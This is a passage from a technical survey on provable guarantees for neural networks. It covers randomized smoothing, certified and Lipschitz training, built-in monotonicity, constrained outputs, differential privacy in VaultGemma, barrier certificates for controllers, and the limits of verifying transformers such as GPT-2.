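The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ, or 1.6. In practice, certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

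The procedure abstains when the lower bound is one half or less. A system can also abstain in ordinary use, where it might take only enough votes to choose a label without calculating a radius. In a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a different label but not an abstention, which an attacker can cause with a change within the certified radius. Such a change cannot take the true majority away from "dog", but it can reduce that majority to 51%, which is too close for a small sample to call.

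In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 100,100 runs of the network and 110 seconds on one graphics processor. Choosing a label from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. Later researchers mostly use 10,000 to 100,000 runs per certificate, and the time depends heavily on the model. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports 6 seconds per photograph for one of its models and 52 minutes for an earlier method, both with 10,000 noisy copies.

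Certifying a new photograph requires repeating this computation, but the certificate works even if someone tampered with the photograph before it arrived. If the tampering moved it by less than the certified radius, the original would have received the same label. That label may still be wrong, since the certificate covers only its stability.

### The effect of image size

The radius formula does not contain the number of pixels, but the guaranteed change per pixel value shrinks as that number grows. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, every value in a 32 × 32 colour image can change by 0.021 at once. The 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many values, and each can change by only 0.003, a seventh as much.

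*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice for certifying against bounded changes to individual values, among noise that treats every value independently and in the same way. The proof uses a network that adds up all d values in the image and compares the total with a threshold. Random increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the noise changes the total by only about σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε changes the total by εd. The attacker therefore needs an ε of only about σ/√d to overcome the noise, and this shrinks as the image grows.

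The theorem covers distance measures from Euclidean distance (p = 2) to the largest change in any one value (p = ∞). For p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the bound does not shrink with image size.

Cohen and colleagues are optimistic because larger images can tolerate more noise. A person or a network can average neighbouring pixels, and averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. If a photograph with four times the resolution in each direction can tolerate four times the noise, its Euclidean radius is also four times larger and the allowance per value stays the same. This works only if the extra pixels mostly repeat their neighbours.

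Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use this repetition differently. They split each image into two smaller ones by taking different pixels from every 2 × 2 block, smooth the two separately and add up the votes. If the winning label has shares p₁ and p₂, the radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 0.5 and both shares at 99%, the radius is 1.64 instead of 1.16. However, each half contains less information, so the shares may be lower. If both fall to 95%, the radius is back to 1.16.

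Xia and colleagues present the method as a way to slow the decline in Euclidean radius as images grow, but for two equal halves, their upper limit improves only by a constant factor of √2. The decline also depends on σ shrinking as the number of values grows, as in their illustration. If σ is fixed, the limit for ordinary smoothing stays at roughly 5σ for images of any size.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the problem lies in the certificates rather than in smoothing. A certificate based on a single vote share must hold for every network with that share, including the least robust one, but the real network's boundary may curve in a way that makes it safer. In tests on small photographs, with noise spread evenly over a ball, slightly larger noise increased the winning label's share for nearly half of the correctly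 classified images. This proves that the usual certificate underestimated the smoothed classifier's robustness on those images.

Their remedy is to test the network with several kinds of noise and combine the results. The smoothed classifier stays the same, so its accuracy does not fall. In theory this can come as close as desired to the best possible certificate, but the number of noise distributions required by the general proof grows exponentially with the number of values. Knowing something about the shape of the boundary in advance can greatly reduce how many distributions are needed.

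### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Most progress since 2019 has come from networks that handle noise better. Many recent systems first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then classify the cleaned copy. The theorem still applies because the cleaning step and the classifier together count as the network.

The table gives certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly.

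| Source | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 44–67%, depending on the noise | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | Up to 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 79% (68% for radius 2.0) | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The highest figures are from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They noticed that the diffusion model often misestimates the noise and leaves distorted images unlike those the classifier was trained on. So they searched for noise that produced especially misleading images and trained the classifier on those. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 74%, compared with 68% after training on images cleaned of ordinary random noise. But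 they certified only 100 photographs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 82%.

Lei and colleagues trained a single model to clean and classify images in one step, and tested it on 500 photographs. Their row combines results from different noise levels. A radius of 2.0 cannot be certified at σ = 0.5, so the 32.6% must come from σ = 1.0, while the 77.4% almost certainly comes from a lower level. No single version of the model is likely to achieve both figures.

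Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, try to avoid this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. Despite the name, their method is unrelated to splitting images. One smoothed model chooses the noise level and a second classifies the image. Both need certificates, because a small change to the image could otherwise switch the noise level and invalidate the radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the certificates' chances of error add up. The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean.

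On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' method did better at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 than an earlier method that also varies the noise. A standard classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better than both, with 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, but it certifies nothing at radius 2.0. At that radius, Sun and colleagues' method reached 17.0% and a classifier with σ fixed at 1.0 reached 24.0%.

Certification can be much faster if the certificate is only approximate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear near the image. This cut the time per ImageNet photograph from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 58.2% at radius 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 67.0%, without training the network on noisy images.

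Those figures are not comparable with those in the table. The confidence bound covers random error in sampling from the approximation, but the radius is not adjusted for error in the approximation itself. That error seems to be large. When the same researchers applied ordinary smoothing to a network trained without noise, the smoothed classifier labeled only 0.4% of photographs correctly, compared with 56.5% after training with noise. If a real vote among noisy copies is almost always wrong or inconclusive, a 67.0% accuracy cannot be that of the theorem's smoothed classifier.

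Even the valid certificates cover only small changes. Brightening a whole photograph by one step out of 255 moves it a distance of 1.52, three times the radius in the table's first column of certified results.

### Deleting and replacing words

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general version of the smoothing theorem that allows non-Gaussian noise and other kinds of data. For text, where adding a small random amount to a word makes no sense, the noise can consist of deleting or replacing words at random.

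Suppose a classifier labels 50-word film reviews as positive or negative. Each noisy copy of a review keeps ten randomly chosen words and replaces the other 40 with blanks, and at least 90% of copies are labeled "positive". If an attacker replaces two words in the review, the label can change only for copies that keep at least one of them. The chance that a copy keeps neither is 40/50 × 39/49, or 64%, so the attack can affect 36% of copies. Even if all of those switched to "negative", 54% of copies would still be labeled "positive", which is a majority. The certificate therefore covers every replacement of any two words, including misspellings and nonsense.

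With three replaced words, the attack affects about half of the copies and could reduce the share classified as "positive" to 40%, so there is no certificate. Keeping five words instead of ten would reduce the affected share to 28%, but the classifier would have to judge a review from a tenth of its words. Inserted words need a different proof because they shift the position of every word after them.

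Another approach replaces each word at random with one from a list of synonyms. If "film", "movie" and "picture" share a list, swapping one for another does not change the distribution of noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier gives the same label however many such swaps an attacker makes. When two synonyms have different lists, each swap changes the distribution somewhat, and the certificate covers only a limited number of swaps. The certificate does not cover words outside the lists, and "picture" has the same list whether it means a film or a photograph.

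The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Rewriting a review in new words can preserve its meaning, but a certificate for two changed words does not cover so many changes. The same certificate does cover replacing "effective" with "ineffective" in a report on a drug, which reverses the meaning. The smoothed classifier must then give both versions of the report the same label, so if the task is to say whether the drug worked, it gets one of them wrong. When each copy keeps ten words out of 50, four in five copies do not contain the decisive word. Smoothing by deletion therefore suits tasks where the evidence is spread over many words, such as recognising the topic of an article, and works badly where a single word determines the answer.

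## Properties built in by training, architecture or an output filter

A verifier may run out of time on a finished network even when the property holds, and randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs of the network for each certificate. Developers can avoid some of this work by building the property in from the start. Some methods make a later proof easier, while others make the property hold for every input, so inputs don't need to be checked individually. All of these methods restrict the network, which usually makes it less accurate.

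### Training against a worst-case bound

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answer too little support. Training for local robustness aims to reduce the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause, which is too hard to calculate exactly. Adversarial training searches for a harmful change and trains on the altered image, but a worse change may exist, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the highest loss. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound, usually from the interval calculation in the section on computer proofs.

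Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "dog", and its loss on a photograph of a dog is ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the dog score minus the cat score. An attack finds an allowed change to the photograph that reduces g to 1.2, for a loss of 0.26. Interval bounds prove only that g never falls below −0.5, for a loss of 0.97. The true worst loss lies between the two. The MTL-IBP method trains on a weighted average of these two losses. With a weight of 0.1 on the upper bound, the training loss is 0.33.

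Including the upper bound pushes the network towards calculations that intervals can bound tightly. For example, a network could calculate 3x and 2x in one layer and subtract them in the next, or it could pass x along. Both give the same output, but if x lies between 0 and 1, intervals give a range of −2 to 3 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second. Methods that compute tighter bounds than intervals do give worse results when used for training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation that tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and therefore harder to minimize.

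The weighted average is not a bound on the worst loss, so training guarantees nothing and a verifier still has to check each image afterwards. The table compares adversarially trained networks from Melis and colleagues with the MTL-IBP networks that Ladner and colleagues report. All have the same seven-layer design. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

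| Images and largest change to each colour value | Adversarial training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: correct under attack | MTL-IBP: standard accuracy | MTL-IBP: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 41.21% | 27.81% |

The adversarially trained networks are more accurate, but almost nothing can be proved about them. Melis and colleagues tried to verify the first ten test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and verified none. The certifiable networks' standard accuracy is about 5 percentage points lower at the two smaller distances and 16 points lower at the largest.

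Better verifiers would not help much at the largest distance. Only 134 of the 2,994 timeouts mentioned earlier were for this network. Even if it were robust in all 134 cases, its certified accuracy would rise only from 35.49% to 36.83%.

Progress at this distance has also stalled. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned several methods systematically and found that plain interval training, a 2019 method, reached 50.98% standard and 35.35% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 54.18% and 35.27%. Published figures are somewhat inflated because researchers commonly choose training settings using the same test images on which they report accuracy. In the paper's experiments, choosing settings on separate images almost always gave worse results.

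### Networks with limited sensitivity

The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its output can change. A function is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L × r. SortNet has L = 1 when distance means the largest change in any one value. Most other work uses Euclidean distance.

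If a developer knows L for the scores that a classifier calculates, a certificate needs only one run of the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the radius within which the label cannot change as

R = (top score − second score)/(√2 L)

Suppose L is 1 and the two highest scores are 5.0 and 3.6. The gap is 1.4, so the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. The gap is divided by √2 because it closes fastest when the top score falls and the second rises by the same amount. If the list of scores moves a distance of 1 in that way, each of the two scores changes by about 0.71, so the gap shrinks by about 1.41, which is √2. Unlike a certificate from smoothing, this one can't be wrong because of unlucky sampling.

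Most ordinary networks are Lipschitz, but their exact L is unknown. Multiplying the layers' individual limits gives an upper bound on L, which is usually far too high. For twenty layers that can each double a distance, the bound is about a million, which shrinks the radius in the example to a millionth of its size. Developers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase a distance, so the whole network's L is at most 1. A ReLU already has this property, and a layer of weights has it if multiplying by the weights never makes a vector longer.

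The simplest way to keep a layer from stretching its input is to divide its weights by the largest stretch they cause, but this can weaken the signal. If a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and shrinks another to a tenth, dividing by 4 leaves lengths in the first direction unchanged and shrinks those in the second to a fortieth. After several such layers, little of the second direction remains, and the gaps between scores become too small for useful certificates. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

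Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get orthogonal matrices. A developer can add a penalty to the loss when a matrix is not orthogonal, but this only makes the matrix close to orthogonal, so the limit is not strict. A formula can convert any set of freely trained numbers into an orthogonal matrix, but this adds computation to each training step. The training program can also start with orthogonal matrices and change them only in ways that keep them orthogonal.

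In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the last approach to train networks with one and two billion parameters. The earlier ImageNet networks in their comparison had 86 million or fewer. They trained a separate network for each of two Euclidean radii. At a radius of 0.14, the larger version had a standard accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. At a radius of 1.0, these fell to 41.0% and 22.4%. Randomized smoothing takes much longer than a Lipschitz network to certify a prediction, but its recent versions certify about half of photographs or more at a radius of 1.0.

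Larger networks may narrow that gap. In a test on 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made the layers four times as wide, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped up to a depth of 64, but doubling that depth brought no further gain.

Training also has to produce a large gap between the top two scores. If they are always nearly equal, the certified distance is too small to be useful, even for a network with L = 1, so developers use a loss that penalises small gaps. Even then, the certificate can underestimate the true distance to a different label, because the scores may change more slowly than L allows.

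The standard attention layers in language models do not fit this approach. They multiply numbers that all depend on the input, so the output's sensitivity to the input has no fixed limit. For example, raising x by 0.1 changes x² by 0.21 when x is 1 and by 20.01 when x is 100. Researchers have designed attention layers with such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of image networks without attention.

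### Monotone and symmetric networks

Sometimes a developer knows which way an output should move when an input changes. Databases, for example, use small networks to estimate how many records a search will return. Widening the price range in a search can never reduce the true number, so the estimate should not fall either. Ladner and colleagues include such networks in their benchmarks, where verifiers check a rule like this after training. The architecture can instead enforce the rule for every pair of inputs.

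The usual method allows only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, such as the ReLU. Suppose w is the width of the price range, c is the number of product categories in the search, and the network's output is

ReLU(2w + c − 3) + 2 ReLU(w + 3c − 4)

Raising w or c cannot lower either sum inside the brackets, because no weight is negative. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and the network adds the two ReLU outputs with positive weights, so the network's output cannot fall. For instance, if c is 1 and w rises from 1 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 4. The same argument holds for any number of layers. The constants −3 and −4 may be negative because they do not depend on the input.

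This design is too restrictive when every activation is a ReLU, because the output can never get flatter as an input grows. The number of matching records, however, stops growing once the price range covers the whole catalogue. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) solves this by alternating the ReLU with a flipped version, min(0, z), which rises until z reaches zero and then stays flat. For a catalogue of 1,000 records, 1,000 + min(0, z − 1,000) rises with z up to 1,000 and then stays there. The paper proves that networks with at least four layers, non-negative weights and these alternating activations can approximate any monotone function.

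A monotone network will still make incorrect predictions if the monotonicity rule built into it is wrong. For example, a model that predicts a patient's risk of death should not have to raise its estimate whenever blood pressure rises, because very low blood pressure is also dangerous, so the developer has to choose which inputs the rule covers.

Symmetry can be built in similarly. A tissue sample under a microscope has no right way up, so turning the image should not change the diagnosis. A simple way to guarantee this for quarter turns is to run the classifier on the image in all four orientations and average the scores. If someone turns the image by 90 degrees, the classifier receives the same four images in a different order, so the average is the same.

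Combining a network's outputs for all four quarter-turn rotations of an image takes four runs instead of one. It guarantees nothing for a turn of 45 degrees, which would require new pixel values between the old ones. Other designs build the symmetry into the layers to save computation. For a list whose order does not matter, such as a patient's medicines, a network can process each item separately and add up the results. A false symmetry does as much harm as a false monotone rule. For example, a digit classifier that gives the same output after a half turn cannot tell 6 from 9.

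### Outputs that must satisfy a rule

The last layer of a network can also correct its output. In the power-grid benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a verifier checks how badly a network's plan could break physical rules, such as the limits on each generator. An added layer can enforce the simpler rules. Suppose three generators must supply exactly 100 megawatts, and the network proposes 42, 35 and 29, which total 106. The layer subtracts 2 from each to get 40, 33 and 27, the plan closest to the proposal with the right total. If the third generator cannot produce more than 25, the closest plan becomes 41, 34 and 25.

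The correction is easy to calculate for fixed totals and limits. It is much harder for the full rules of an electricity grid, which involve products, squares and sines, and it is impossible if no plan satisfies every rule. A plan that meets the rules may still be a poor one. If the forecast demand was 100 megawatts but the city needs 120, the corrected plan still supplies exactly 100.

Developers can use constrained decoding to make a language model's output follow a format. A program tracks which tokens the format's rules allow next, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens. Every finished answer then follows the format, although an answer cut off by a length limit may not.

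Valid syntax does not make the content true. Suppose a hospital uses a model to turn doctors' notes into records, and the format requires a drug from an approved list and a dose in whole milligrams. A record of 5,000 mg of paracetamol follows the format, but if the doctor wrote 500 mg, the dose is ten times too high. An upper limit of 1,000 mg would block that record but not one that wrongly gives 1,000 mg. If the doctor wrote no dose and the format requires one, the model has to invent it.

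Constrained decoding can even make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the only allowed answers are "New York" and "Boston". The model gives "Boston" a probability of 10% and "New" a probability of 90%, but it almost always follows "New" with "Zealand" and follows it with "York" only 1% of the time. Without constraints, it would write "Boston" 10% of the time and "New York" 0.9% of the time. With constraints, only "York" can follow "New", so the model writes "New York" 90% of the time.

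An output filter avoids this problem by checking finished answers and rerunning the model whenever an answer breaks the rules. The answer is then "Boston" 92% of the time, as the model's probabilities imply. But only 10.9% of attempts give an allowed answer, so the model needs about nine attempts on average. A filter can enforce any rule that a program can check. For example, it can check the format of a dose, but not whether the doctor ordered that dose.

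### Limiting the influence of a training record

Language models can memorize passages from their training data, including personal details, and repeat them. Differential privacy is a property of the training process rather than of particular outputs. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, and so how much the model can reveal about that record.

The definition compares two sets of training data that differ in a single record. Training must involve some randomness, so each set of data leads to a range of possible models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

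P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

An old survey method shows how this works. A researcher asks people whether they have ever taken drugs, and each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. For either answer, the two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. No single answer proves whether that person has taken drugs, but the researcher can estimate how common drug use is from many answers.

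A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training data, and already knows all the other records. With an ε of 0.1, studying the model can raise that chance to at most 52.5%. The limit is 88% with an ε of 2 and more than 99.99% with an ε of 10. These figures ignore δ, which allows a small probability that the limit fails and so should be tiny.

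The usual training method works in small steps. Each step calculates how each example in a batch would change the model, and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit down to that limit. It then sums the changes and adds random noise. A single example can shift the total by no more than the limit, and the noise hides that shift. The required noise does not grow with the batch, so it distorts the total proportionally less in large batches, but large batches take more computation.

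In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a Google language model with one billion parameters. Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 text sequences. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The guarantee treats each sequence as one record, so it protects a sequence, not a person or a fact. The training program splits long documents into several sequences. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a group of seven copies, the standard calculation multiplies ε by seven, to 14, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 1.2 million. That is practically no protection, and a phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages has even less.

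Training with differential privacy also made VaultGemma less capable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests for VaultGemma, for a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
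| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older design, so privacy explains only part of its difference from Gemma 3. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as those trained without privacy roughly five years earlier.

They also tested for memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checking whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. They found no matches, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had some. If the passages count as independent, the rule of three puts the memorization rate for such passages below about three in a million. The theorem also covers attacks that nobody has tried, but its limit is looser.

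Differential privacy does not prevent a model from learning general facts that reveal something about a person. If a model learns from medical records that smoking causes lung cancer, anyone who knows that a man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. The model would have learned this without his record, so the guarantee does not cover it. If a developer uses differential privacy only in a later stage of training, such as adapting a model to a hospital's records, the original training data is unprotected.

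### Keeping a controller in a safe region

A controller chooses actions again and again, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A single output can be harmless and still lead to a position from which a crash is unavoidable. Engineers deal with this using a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that meets three conditions:

1. h is zero or more in every state where the system may start.
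2. h is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If h is zero or more now, the controller's action keeps it at zero or more.

The system starts with h at zero or more, and the third condition keeps h there, so by the second condition the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Take a car that drives straight towards a wall. It is d metres away, travels at v metres per second and can slow down by up to 5 metres per second in each second. The distance it needs to stop is v²/(2 × 5), so a suitable function is

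h = d − v²/10

Here h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 40 metres to stop, so h is 5 when the wall is 45 metres away. If the car hits the wall, d is zero while v is positive, so h is negative, as the second condition requires. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. The third condition therefore holds for any controller that brakes fully before h falls below zero.

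A neural network that drives the car may not brake in time, so a safety filter checks each of its commands and replaces the dangerous ones. Suppose the filter acts ten times a second and the network never brakes. When the wall is 45 metres away, another tenth of a second at 20 metres per second reduces h from 5 to 3, so the filter allows the network's command. At 41 metres, h is 1 and another tenth of a second would reduce it to −1, so the filter brakes fully instead. A tenth of a second later, the car is 39.0 metres away and moving at 19.5 metres per second, and h is still 1. If the filter keeps braking, the car stops one metre from the wall.

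The proof concerns only the filter and the motion of the car, so it holds even if the network is huge, badly trained or under an attacker's control. However, the filter may override good commands, and its late emergency stops are unpleasant. A common alternative limits how fast h may fall, for example to no more than h metres per second. At 20 metres per second with h at 5, the car must then slow down by at least 3.75 metres per second every second. Braking starts earlier, when h falls to 20, and builds up gradually.

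The main assumption is that the dynamics model, which describes how the system responds to each action, is accurate. If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 3 metres per second each second, it needs 67 metres to stop. The filter still starts braking at 41 metres, so the car hits the wall at about 12 metres per second, or 45 km/h. A half-second delay in the brakes would use up 10 metres that the formula does not include. An error in the measured distance has a similar effect.

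Engineers can design for the worst conditions they expect. With a braking limit of 3, the function becomes h = d − v²/6, and the filter also keeps the car safe on wet roads. But the car has to brake much earlier on dry roads, and ice may still be worse than the designers assumed. No filter can keep the system safe if it starts outside the safe region. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the car at 20 metres per second, h is −25 under the original formula, and no command can prevent a collision.

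For more complicated systems, researchers may not know a suitable formula, so they train a second neural network to serve as h. They then have to prove that this network meets the conditions. Verifiers attempt such proofs for nine control tasks in one of the competition benchmarks described earlier.

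## How far proofs reach into language models

The control networks in those proofs have at most a few thousand parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million, and current language models are far larger. The coverage guarantees for language models described earlier avoid the problem of size because they use only a model's outputs, but they guarantee only an average rate. A proof about the model's calculations could cover every input in a region. So far, researchers have such proofs for small text classifiers, for a toy model that picks the largest of four numbers, and for separate parts of larger models.

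### Why transformers are hard to bound

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In the attention part of a layer, the layer computes three more lists from each token's list, called the query, key and value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 (softmax), and uses the weights to average the values.

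Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by one another, while a ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights. Suppose one entry of a query, q, and one entry of a key, k, both lie between −1 and 1. Their product forms a saddle-shaped surface, and linear relaxation bounds that surface from above with a plane. The plane q − k + 1 is a valid bound that equals the product when q and k are both 1, but when q is 1 and k is −1, it gives 3 while the product is −1. The plane k − q + 1 is exact at that second point but is too high by 4 when q is −1 and k is 1. No single plane is close to the surface everywhere, and each attention score adds up dozens of such products.

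The softmax step loses precision if a verifier tracks only the range of each weight, because the weights must also sum to 1. Suppose one word's weight lies between 0.45 and 0.6, a second word's between 0.2 and 0.5, and a third's between 0.2 and 0.3. The first and third words take at least 0.65 between them, so the second can have at most 0.35, which is always less than the first. The ranges alone don't rule out the second word getting more weight than the first. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the constraint that the weights sum to 1 into its calculations.

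Approximation errors also grow from layer to layer. For a toy transformer with four layers, Zhang and colleagues calculated how far its output could depart from a linear approximation when each input number changes by up to 0.005. The proved limit was 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three. The largest departures they found by sampling, even with 50% added as a safety margin, were 0.005, 0.013 and 0.061. The proved limits are therefore probably much larger than the true maximum departures, and a verifier cannot prove much with limits this loose.

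Another difficulty is that words are discrete, while most proofs cover small continuous changes to embeddings. Zhang and colleagues mostly use distances of up to 0.002, and they estimate that 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. A region that small contains no sentence except the original, and running the model on that sentence already gives its answer. A larger region can enclose a list of synonyms or paraphrases, but it also contains points that match no text, as do the boxes around sentences in the verification competition. Its wider ranges also make the bounds looser.

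### Small classifiers and GPT-2

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reduces the error from products. Any weighted average of the two planes above is also a valid upper bound, so the paper's program can adjust the weights for each product to make the final bound as tight as possible without invalidating the proof.

They tested this on ten transformers, with one to six layers, that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each of the 1,400 tasks was to find the largest distance that one word's embedding could provably move without changing the label. With six layers, the method proved distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method did. With one layer it made little difference, because less error had accumulated. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) instead aims to tighten the softmax step. Both approaches strengthen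 existing proofs, but proving that a review's label survives a change to one word is still far from proving something about a chatbot's answers.

The largest model in this line of research is GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues checked whether its top choice for the next token stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings changes by up to a stated amount. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, too many to analyse one by one, so they compared the top 20 in detail and used a cruder bound for the other 50,237, based on how far the model's final hidden state can move.

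The table shows results for 50 inputs to GPT-2 and 100 sentences given to BERT-tiny, a classifier with 4.4 million parameters. An input survives the attack if a search finds no harmful change to it.

| Largest change to each number | BERT-tiny: passed the check | BERT-tiny: survived the attack | GPT-2: passed the check | GPT-2: survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
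| 0.001 | 97% | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 40% | 90% |

The check on GPT-2 relies on estimates from samples, so it is not a proof, although Zhang and colleagues call the inputs that pass "certified". To estimate a limit on how far the last internal list can move, they changed each input at random 20 times, took the largest movement and doubled it. They also estimated the error of their linear approximation from samples. In an earlier draft they multiplied by 1.5, and attacks changed the top token for two inputs that had passed. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures and lowered the pass rate at a distance of 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

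Nothing proves that a factor of 2 is enough. With eight tokens, GPT-2's input has 6,144 numbers, and random changes to them mostly cancel, as in the earlier argument about noise and image size. If the output were simply the sum of these numbers, random changes would typically move it about 78 times less than the worst change. The gap may be smaller for GPT-2, but we can't tell from the samples.

Zhang and colleagues defend the method by noting that a proved limit always exists as a fallback, and that on the toy transformer their sampled estimate was never more than 1.33% of that limit. This comparison does not support the estimate, because a number far below a valid upper limit can also be below the true value. Using the proved limit instead would have made the allowance for error at least 75 times larger on the toy model, and a similar increase on GPT-2 would probably leave few inputs passing.

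They also report no counterexample in 450 checks, but the checks covered only 150 different inputs, and they had chosen the factor by looking at failures on some of those inputs. Even if the inputs had been fresh and the attack perfect, finding no failures among the 49 GPT-2 inputs that passed at the smallest distance would still be compatible with a false pass rate of up to 6%. The 40% is therefore the share of inputs that passed a strict test, which is useful evidence of stability but doesn't rule out a harmful change near any of those inputs.

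### Compact proofs

Checking neighbourhoods one at a time does not establish a model's accuracy over all inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries to prove a lower bound on that accuracy. It uses mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained model's behaviour through the calculations of its parts. A correct explanation should allow a much shorter proof than running the model on every input.

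The toy task is to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 151 transformers trained on it, each with a single attention layer, had an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all, but with ten numbers instead of four there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

All the models work in much the same way. They give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 40 times as much as 47.

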